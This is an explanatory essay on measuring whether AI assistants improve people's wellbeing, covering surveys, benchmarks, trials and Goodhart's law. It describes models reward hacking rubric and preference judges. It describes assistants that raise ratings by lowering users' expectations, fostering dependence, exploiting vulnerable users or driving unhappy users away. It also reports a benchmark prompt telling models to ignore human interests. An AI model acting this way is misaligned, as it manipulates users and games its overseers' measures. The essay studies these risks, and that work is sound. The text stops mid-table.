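Suppose 1,000 people try a new assistant, and afterwards 800 have wellbeing scores of 7 and 200 have scores of 3. Their average is 6.2, slightly worse than the 6.3 in a comparison group where everybody replies. If half of the unhappy 200 never answer, the average among the rest is about 6.6, and the assistant appears to have helped when it did harm. The bias can also go the other way, because someone who has solved their problem may delete the app and never see the survey.

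A company could press people harder for ratings or track them through other data, but either would make the privacy problem worse. To reward particular answers, it would have to link Nina's later ratings to what the assistant told her and keep both for months. The record might show that in March she asked about leaving her partner, and that in June she rated her life 3. She might reasonably worry that it would leak or that her partner would find it.

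A randomised trial can work with much less information, just which assistant Nina had and how she rated her life. Without random assignment, researchers would also want to know about her income, health and family, to separate their effects from the assistant's.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and a risk to privacy, and they want them to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives over the long run without anyone checking how. That is a good argument for running the surveys, but the answers would still be noisy. Asking only volunteers may also leave out the people a developer most needs to hear from, such as those too ashamed of how much they rely on a chatbot to answer questions about it.

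### Evaluating a system and rewarding it

The existing scales seem good enough for comparing two finished assistants. The developer would randomly assign several thousand people to each, ask how their lives are going before and after, and keep asking long enough to catch late effects. Ideally, it would also ask them to rate the part of life the assistant is meant to help with, and publish how many people in each group stopped replying. A clear difference in life satisfaction would then be decent evidence that one assistant was better for people, though the exact number of WELLBYs would be less reliable.

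The same survey makes a poor reward. Nina's rating six months later reflects her health, her job and how she uses the scale, and we can't tell from it which of several hundred replies helped. It also arrives long after the training run ends. Collecting more ratings would average out some of the noise, but training would still reinforce any flaw the ratings share, such as rising when people expect less.

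Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them. Evaluation alone would influence which assistants people get, since a company could refuse to release one that did badly. But a six-month trial with 12,544 people that picks the better of two assistants gives the developer at most one bit of information. A training run has to score thousands of separate replies, which would require something much quicker than a survey.

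## Do today's systems make people better off?

Some researchers score what models write, which is quick enough to repeat for every new release, but nobody has yet shown that users of a higher-scoring model end up better off. Others follow people who use a chatbot or an app and ask how they are doing weeks or months later. These studies measure wellbeing itself, but mostly with systems that are now a year or more old.

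### Marking a model for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Gloo, a company that supplies technology to churches, directed the work. More than three quarters of the benchmark's 1,229 questions have a known answer, such as which hormone links obesity to womb cancer. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. LLM judges score the advice using 25 yes-or-no questions with different weights, and each judge is told to act as an expert on one of the seven dimensions.

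Judges can also mark answers to questions outside their own dimension. If a user asks how to invest for retirement and the model suggests talking it over with family, the relationships judge marks that answer too. Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for its factual questions, one for its advice questions, and one for advice on other subjects that touches on it. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70, but a geometric mean of only about 62. A second geometric mean combines the seven dimension scores into one number.

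In the first round, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 28 models, with 72, and the average was 60. The designers wanted at least 90, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Models averaged highest on money, at 81, and lowest on faith, at 35.

Whether faith belongs on the list is debatable. Harvard's Tyler VanderWeele, whose work supplied the other six dimensions, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Gloo and its partners added faith because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, found that people in active churches tend to flourish. Without its 43 for faith, o3 would have scored 78 overall.

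The judges' questions also reflect views about how to treat people. About 30 points are available for each answer, 12 of them for how well it reflects the principles of the dimension. If the judge thinks an answer will promote harm, it loses 100 points, which reduces its score to zero. An answer can earn up to 2.25 points for being persuasive, exhorting the reader in line with clear values and strongly encouraging action that fits the dimension, but only one point for being open about its assumptions and uncertainties. If Nina asked about her relationship, an answer that pressed her to repair it could earn all the points for persuasion, while one that laid out her options and left the choice to her probably wouldn't earn them, though it could earn a point for prompting reflection.

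Gloo has since made an openly religious version. *The Flourishing AI Benchmark* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) marks answers against a Christian understanding of a good life. It describes chatbots as instruments of "digital catechesis", meaning that they shape people's moral outlook as well as informing them. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), all 36 models in the June 2026 round scored lower on this version than on the general one. Scores in the faith dimension fell by an average of 30 points. Overall scores fell by 16 to 19 points for Claude models, but by only 4 for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2.

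Both versions use the same questions, so a flourishing score depends on whose idea of flourishing the judge applies. Religious researchers also want different things from a model. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a project at four religious universities that asked 1,125 American adults when they expected religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers think a model should recognise when spiritual resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A model that did this well would leave God out of many answers, so it could lose marks on Gloo's Christian version.

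Some of the scores also look unreliable. More than a fifth of the original questions came from an older test in which the model classifies each of two short scenarios as clearly wrong or not by ordinary American standards. GPT-4o mini got 6% of these right, although guessing among the four possible answers would get about 25%. A fault in how the test was run or marked seems a likelier explanation than a lack of moral sense, especially as the judges gave the same model 85 for its advice on character. In the later rounds, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual character questions fell from 83% in December to 37% in June, although Gloo kept the configuration the same.

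The score of GPT OSS 120B rose over the same six months. The model's published weights don't change, so the increase must have come from how it was run, from chance or from the judges. Gloo used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges in both rounds and points out that it can't control how those models change. The best general scores are now 83 to 84, but they aren't comparable with o3's 72 because the question set had shrunk to 807 questions by the end of 2025, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025).

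### Tests that put models under pressure

Building Humane Technology made HumaneBench to test whether models put users' wellbeing first and how easily someone can make them stop. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes its 800 realistic situations, from a teenager's worries about their body to pressure in an unhealthy relationship. Built In explains that the benchmark scores responses on eight principles, including respect for users' attention. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well.

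Hardly any user would write such a prompt, but a company that builds a companion app on another company's model can put one in instructions its customers don't see. The result is therefore better evidence of what a cynical app maker could do than of what happens in ordinary use of ChatGPT.

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners launched in October 2026, is much larger. It has 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour (460 desirable, 349 undesirable). The metrics come from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Reading the Label on AI*), so the three tests aren't independent. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user and secretly tries to draw the tested model into the failure. Ten models went through both versions of every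 situation, which makes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. These percentages are for whole conversations, so they don't measure how often a single reply goes wrong. A model with a 6% chance of showing the undesirable behaviour in each of ten replies would avoid it in only about 54% of conversations. The simulated users were also unusually persistent. In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, experts judged that 70.9% of sampled conversations put the model under significant or extreme pressure.

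Pressing a model over several turns can reveal behaviour that a single question would miss. One model first asked a stressed student for their own ideas, but a few turns later it gave them a complete essay. Another helped a user weigh a job offer in a balanced way, then told them to decline it when they insisted on a definite answer. In emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep chatting only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names only 13.3% of the time. With simulated teenagers, they were 26.7 percentage points less likely than with adults to suggest small steps to try unaided, although teenagers may need those more.

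Some of the metrics are open to dispute. Models scored only 34.9% on avoiding harm to physical health, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without a clinician's oversight. That may well be a harm for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, but someone who can't afford a doctor might prefer a model that does badly on this metric.

A panel of outside experts checked the LLM judge on 18 of the metrics, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was a respectable 0.667. This means the judge got two thirds of the way from chance agreement, which these figures imply was about 50%, to perfect agreement. The experts agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. They don't seem to share a clear idea of what some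 of these behaviours look like, which is a problem that a better LLM judge can't fix.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that the models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding undesirable behaviour but by only 15.9 in showing desirable behaviour. If the scores reflect real effects on users' lives, the choice of model matters mostly because some models may do more harm than others. The MIT Media Lab accepts that a model can pass a test of supporting people's agency without making anyone more autonomous.

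### A new contest to win

The MIT team doesn't name a best model and lets readers decide which areas they care about. ImpactBench began at a workshop that wasn't meant to produce another of the usual leaderboards, according to Building Humane Technology's *The measurement problem we can't ignore*. Even so, its website ranks the models and gives each one an "AI Nutrition Label" that parents or journalists can compare side by side. At least one company will probably use a good label in an advertisement.

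Some companies have already begun to compete on wellbeing benchmarks. Gloo publishes a leaderboard, and Gloo (2025) announced that models it had tuned on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on the faith dimension of its own Christian benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a test of mental health conversations that the company had developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports ImpactBench, which scores Google's models among others. These companies are helping to create tests that score their own products, though that doesn't mean the results are biased.

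Labs could also train their models for these exams. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* documents the software so that anyone can run or modify it. A lab could generate thousands of new conversations and use the judge's verdicts as a reward.

Competition on a benchmark might do people good when it targets a narrow, clearly bad behaviour. When a simulated user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did, it eventually called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". Competition to stop models doing that would be welcome. Broad marks for flourishing are easier to earn without giving better advice. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives credit for mentioning relationships in an answer about pensions, so a model could learn to add "talk to your family" to all its financial advice, even when a user's family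 has just robbed them.

### Does good advice help?

People with experience of advising others seem to think that models are good at it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff rated replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They compared two highly rated human comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They ranked both models' replies above even the top-rated human comment, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

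Raters scored GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Progress on standard benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee advice that raters consider better. But the raters were only predicting what would help, and nobody in the study experienced the effects of the advice.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested what happens when people act on such advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers varied how much the model's instructions stressed safety and practical steps, and whether the model could see the person's details. The ninth group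 talked to the same model about hobbies.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where GPT-4o had offered suggestions anyway. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

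The advice made no detectable lasting difference to how participants felt. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and wellbeing into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had fallen 0.09 behind the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about one's problems is unpleasant. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. One unit of such a score is usually close to one standard deviation, so any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

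People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. The pattern was at least as strong in the hobby group, so the difference may not come from what GPT-4o advised. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better later, whatever the advice is.

The trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it, because every participant talked to it. Wellbeing returned roughly to its starting level in both the advice and hobby groups, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had much lasting effect. Participants whose advice drew on personal details scored slightly higher at the follow-up than those who got impersonal advice (by 0.05), but no higher than the hobby group.

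The trial didn't find much harm either. In each group, between 6% and 8% of people got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety. However, the researchers had added a filter to block harmful replies, without which 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. A single 20-minute conversation is also a poor guide to what happens to someone like Nina, who asks for reassurance every night.

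### Apps designed to improve wellbeing

Two trials of purpose-built apps had better results. The first tested Flourish, in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks students how they are feeling and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. The app group was supposed to use it at least two days a week and averaged about three and a half.

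By the sixth week, the app group reported positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting-list group. Loneliness fell faster in the app group, and belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing declined in the waiting-list group but held steady in the app group. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings didn't change detectably, possibly because most of the students weren't ill at the start.

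These findings are fragile. The study's main test was whether the two groups diverged over time on eight measures of emotional, social and overall wellbeing. A strict correction for eight comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the smallest was 0.020. That correction is conservative for measures that tend to move together, and nearly all of them moved in the app's favour, so the benefits may well be real. The figures for the last survey also suggest that only about 350 of the students answered it. Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it, although researchers without such ties collected the data.

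The second trial was larger and longer. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood. They used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress. Half got the app free from the start, and the other half after six months. The study ran from April to December 2025. The Agency Fund paid for it, and the researchers declare no conflicts of interest.

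Access to the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations over six months, an effect the researchers consider comparable to that of therapy or medication. Severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. Women with the app also slept better and missed less work. They were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have replaced human care. Experts asked to forecast the results had expected smaller effects.

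In the first week 82% of the women opened the app, but by six months fewer than 10% were active, and use averaged about four hours over the whole period. The benefits still lasted, and women with the app were doing more of what it recommends, such as breathing exercises and regular bedtimes. Better sleep and other healthy habits accounted for up to half of the gain.

The researchers also randomly extended some women's access from three months to six, which raised use by 39% but produced no further benefit. After two months, only 36% of the women were still active. A company that judged its product by engagement would have considered Mindsurf a failure at that point and might have redesigned it to bring them back. Angelucci and colleagues point out that a business selling subscriptions would earn little from users who get better and leave.

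### People who keep coming back

People who start using companion chatbots keep using them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. The study ran from September 2024 to May 2026. It had no comparison group, and users chose how much to chat.

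People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely, a year later, to use them for companionship and tell them personal things. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, 217 described them at least partly as companions, up from 173 at the first.

Heavier chatbot use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. But people who kept using chatbots heavily had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the start. A person whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued heavy use. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing, so the researchers think that chatbots displace human company.

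That may be right, but the second survey measured chatbot use, human company and wellbeing all at once. If someone's closest friend moved away between the two surveys, they would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps use the chatbot more. The figures would look the same as if chatbot use had replaced time with the friend. Only 439 people, 37% of the original group, answered the second survey, so the missing answers could have biased the result in either direction.

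In a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in 2025, Fang and colleagues randomised part of what Zhang and colleagues could only observe. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These assignments made little consistent difference to loneliness or dependence. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely.

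### Why the results differ

| Study | System | Compared with | Who decided how much to use it | Difference in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-4o from May 2024 | A hobby chat with the same model | The researchers: one 20-minute session | None that lasted |
| Flourish | Wellbeing app, late 2024 | A waiting list | Users, above a minimum of twice a week | Small gains, mainly in positive feelings and social life |
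| Mindsurf | CBT app, 2025 | Women who got the app later | Users | 0.29 standard deviations better mental health |
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Other versions of the chatbot | Users, above a minimum of five minutes a day | Little between versions; heavier users did worse |
| Character.AI panel | Companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026 | Lighter users | Users | Slightly worse with sustained use |

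Much of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups. Suppose any pleasant conversation improves someone's wellbeing by 0.2 points and good advice adds another 0.05. The adviser's measured benefit would be 0.25 points in a trial against a waiting list, but only 0.05 in a trial against a hobby chat. Both results would be correct, but comparing an app with a waiting list is better for learning whether it's worth offering at all, while comparing it with another activity is better for learning whether its particular design matters.

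Comparing app users with people on a waiting list also inflates results. People know whether they have the app, and those who do may expect to feel better or want to please the researchers. Those still waiting may be disappointed or delay looking for other help. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of Flourish's benefits could come from feeling supported rather than from anything specific to the app. Mindsurf's results are harder to explain entirely in this way because they lasted months after most women had stopped using it, but the women reported their own symptoms, sleep and missed work.

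The purpose-built apps may also have worked because they are better designed. Flourish and Mindsurf prompt people to do things that psychologists already had reason to think would help, while GPT-4o in the British trial gave advice in a single session and never followed it up. But the exercises may have helped more than the AI did. Neither trial gave a third group the same exercises in a booklet, or access to an ordinary chatbot. Mindsurf's participants also had more room to improve than a cross-section of the British public, because they were distressed women who had volunteered for help.

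Heavy use looks harmful in the two studies where people chose how much to chat, but not in the Mindsurf experiment, where people were randomly chosen to get three more months with the app. Lonely people may chat more, which could explain the difference. But extra time with a CBT app is probably not much like extra time with a romantic companion, so the Mindsurf result doesn't show that Character.AI is harmless. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion more or less and follow them for a year, which would be expensive and, if heavy use is harmful, ethically difficult.

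The age of the systems studied makes all this evidence harder to apply today. GPT-4o, the model in the British trial, was two and a half years old by late 2026, and newer models may advise better or worse. ImpactBench covers much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but has no data on real users. Researchers could improve the evidence fairly cheaply by running the systems from past trials through the behavioural tests and checking whether the ones that helped people score better.

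The case for a wellbeing objective most needs a trial that compares the wellbeing of people using models trained on different objectives, and nobody appears to have published one. The British researchers changed the instructions to a single model. The trials of Flourish and Mindsurf each compared the app with no app, and the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied the voice and the topic. Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments mostly measured intentions.

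Meta's test of chatbots trained on heart reactions came closest to answering whether training for approval leaves people worse off. It was the right experiment for that question, but Meta counted heart reactions instead of measuring users' wellbeing.

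## What happens when a measure of wellbeing is optimised hard?

Even if researchers ran the missing trials and found a survey or an LLM judge that tracked wellbeing well, training on that measure could still leave people worse off. The trials would have tested it on the answers models give now, and training would produce different ones. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to several different failures, some much worse than others.

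### How measures and targets come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. High scores come partly from real quality and partly from luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Suppose the true benefit of a chatbot's replies and the error in measuring it both follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply that scores 4 points above average will be only about 2 points better than average. Higher scores still mean better replies on average, so this error can't make training harmful by itself.

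In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes people or models outside the range where the measure tracked wellbeing. People who see friends three evenings a week may be happier than people who see them once, but that is little evidence of how people would fare if an assistant filled all seven. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

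Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for, like a teacher who raises students' marks by altering them. If people whose lives are going well write more cheerful messages, a developer might reward a model for cheerful messages from users. An assistant that offered to make users' messages sound more cheerful could then score well without improving anyone's life.

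In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own goals exploit the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. If a company paid managers according to users' life satisfaction, the managers might send the survey just after users' payday. A model in training can have much the same effect without any plan to exploit the measure, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

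### Leaving something out

A measure can also do harm when it is accurate about everything it covers. Suppose an assistant helps someone divide 12 units of effort among mood, relationships and competence, meaning what they can do for themselves. The person's true wellbeing is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one of them adds less than the one before. The developer can't measure competence, so the measure is √mood + √relationships.

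| Mood, relationships, competence | Measure | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first, moving effort away from competence raises both the measure and wellbeing, because competence is getting more than its share. After (4, 4, 4), the measure keeps rising while the person's life gets worse, and by (5, 5, 2) they are slightly worse off than when they started. The last steps do the most damage. Taking the final 0.1 units away from competence lowers wellbeing by about 0.32 points and raises the measure by only 0.02. The developer would see no sign of this on their screen, because the measure rises at every step.

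*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several things and always want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A machine optimises a measure that covers only some of these things. If the process settles, everything the measure leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. For example, suppose the measure covers mood but not competence. If competence were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the measure by shifting effort from competence to mood, so the process would not have settled.

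They also proved a stronger result, that true utility can fall below any given level, under two more assumptions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough to bring utility down that far. The example above doesn't meet these assumptions, since competence stops falling at zero and wellbeing at 4.90.

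Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the stronger theorem rules out any utility function with a floor, although proxies can obviously do harm even if there's a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if people now have some of an omitted good and every possible situation with the minimum amount of that good is worse than the present one. In the example, the best life without any competence scores 4.90 and the starting point scores 5.91, so the condition holds and enough optimisation must do harm.

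The effect of optimising depends heavily on where a person starts. Someone at (0.5, 0.5, 11), who is extremely capable but lonely and miserable, has a true wellbeing of only 4.73, so even optimising the measure to the very end would improve their life slightly. An incomplete measure is therefore most dangerous for people whose lives are already fairly balanced. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run, so we can't tell from them how soon the harm begins.

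*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) links the danger to the system's capability. It studies fixed objectives that score outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, instead of actions, such as whether the doctor lied. In its model, the great majority of possible outcomes are worth much less to people than the present, so a system that can reach almost any of them, guided by a score that captures only part of what people want, will tend to reach a terrible one. Improving the objective enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information. In the model, clumsy or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

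The result counts against relying only on an objective about outcomes, such as "make the user's life go better", without one about actions, such as "don't deceive the user". But it concerns systems far more powerful than a chatbot choosing a reply. For chatbots, the evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments.

### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Developers can't normally see whether the true objective is falling during training, because if they could measure it easily, they would train on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got round this by using a large preference model's scores as the "gold" standard in place of human judgments. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller preference models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

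The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. To describe the pattern, the researchers used KL divergence, which measures how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. They also tested a simple form of optimisation called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the preference model picks one. The gold score then followed

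R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are numbers that depend on the preference model. A formula fitted on up to 1,000 answers correctly predicted what would happen with 60,000.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.00, when the preference model picks the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 scores only 0.66, hardly more than the 0.64 from picking the best of four. Nearly all the extra searching has gone into finding answers that the preference model overrates. Gao and colleagues note that random error of the basketball kind can't explain this, because it would shrink the gains without ever reversing them.

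Larger preference models and more data helped, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. The language model's size made little difference to how much it over-optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate preference model.

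According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original model that the developer allows. The formula very closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the original model gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

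A small dataset can apparently achieve much of what a huge one can, which could help with wellbeing, where good data will always be scarce. But the labels in these experiments came from the gold standard itself, sometimes with random noise added. More comparisons won't correct an error that all the labels share, such as a tendency to rate comforting answers too highly.

Recent work has also found over-optimisation when an LLM judge marks answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), a kind of reward much closer to the flourishing benchmarks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and checked with an independent score. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The independent score then declined and was below its peak at step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the independent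 score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this by treating the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Judges may favour length, flattery or self-praise. Once real improvements become hard to find, training raises the score more by exploiting these biases than by improving quality. A judge of wellbeing probably has biases of its own, such as giving higher scores to answers that mention gratitude.

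### When staying close to the original model isn't enough

Developers usually limit over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, so an answer the original model would hardly ever give needs a much higher reward for training to favour it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

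Suppose one answer in a million fools the scorer, and training raises that to one in a thousand. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, less than a hundredth of the divergence from picking the best of four answers. If each such answer gets 10,000 undeserved points, the average reward rises by 10 while the KL penalty barely increases. The other 99.9% of answers stay as they were, and users are no better off. If the scorer's errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-in-a-million error is only about 5 points. The same shift would then raise the average by just 0.005, so any large rise in reward would have to come from other changes in the model's answers.

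Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. If the tail is light and the errors are unrelated to true quality, relaxing the KL penalty improves true quality without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising is merely useless ("weak Goodhart") or harmful ("strong Goodhart").

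Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models and found that both seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring about those models. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and they expect some future rewards to have heavy tails.

Wellbeing surveys can avoid this disaster because their scores are bounded. On a 0 to 10 scale, no error can exceed 10 points, so if one answer in a thousand fooled the scorer, the average would rise by at most 0.01. But the bound has to apply to each score. If the developer caps only the reward for the average and the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach the cap through a few hugely overrated answers and has little reason to improve the rest. A reward that counted WELLBYs across everyone an agent affected would also lose much of this protection, since an error in the number of people could be enormous.

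Putting bounds on a measure doesn't protect the parts of wellbeing it leaves out. In the example with mood, relationships and competence, every number stays below 6.01 and the person still ends up worse off.

### Changing the person instead of their life

These problems could also arise with a measure of steel strength or crop yields. A measure of wellbeing has an additional problem, because the assistant talks to the person whose answers determine its score and can raise the score by influencing how that person answers.

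The easiest way to raise people's ratings is often to lower their expectations, for example by persuading Nina that most couples are like hers. That might take a week, while improving the relationship enough to raise her rating by the same amount might take months of difficult conversations, some of which her partner will refuse to have. Both methods earn the same reward, so training will more often produce the easier one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces this worry to work on recommender systems, which gain by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

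An assistant could also teach people to report contentment without making them any more content. It might have Nina list three things she is grateful for just before the survey appears, or tell her that people who rate their lives badly tend to stay stuck. She would then answer 7 instead of 5, though neither her standards nor her evenings had changed. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart. Having someone else run the survey at a random time would stop the assistant from prompting her just beforehand, but it wouldn't correct for a habit of positive answers that the assistant had encouraged for months.

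Dependence is harder to detect, because it can look like a benefit. Suppose Nina's evenings score 6 before she has an assistant. After a year, they score 6 when she uses it and 4 when she can't. She has gained nothing and lost the ability to cope alone, but a developer who compares her evenings with and without the assistant will credit it with 2 points. A randomised trial that took the assistant away from half of its current users would make the same error, because those users would feel worse without it. The right comparison is with people who never had it. Training could also make only some users dependent, since the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to single out the 2% of users it could exploit.

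The score can also rise because unhappy people leave. If eight users rate their lives 7 and two rate them 2, driving away the two unhappy ones raises the average as much as improving all ten lives by a point. If the developer rewards only conversations whose users later answer a survey, a cold reply that drives a miserable person away may go unpenalised, because that person never answers the survey. This is an inference from how such a reward would work, and we don't yet know how often it would happen in real training.

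### Whose preferences should count?

Changing people isn't always wrong. Teachers and therapists do it as part of their job, and Nina might be glad if an assistant made her braver. A developer therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why that is difficult in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function, R, for the whole interaction. Carroll and colleagues give the person a changeable state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a different reward function, R_θ, for each state. The machine's actions affect both the world and θ. The total score is ∑ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is what the machine does. The designer must decide which θ to use.

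In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea now, so the first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100. Once he believes them, he loves hearing more, so each further push scores +100. If the designer counts what Bob thinks at each moment, the total score for pushing him is positive from the third step onwards. If the designer counts Bob's original view throughout, the AI leaves him alone, but it would also keep someone who already believed in conspiracies from ever changing their mind.

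They compare eight possible objectives, and each has a cost:

| What the designer counts | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | They are the one living through it | It can pay to change them early and collect the reward later |
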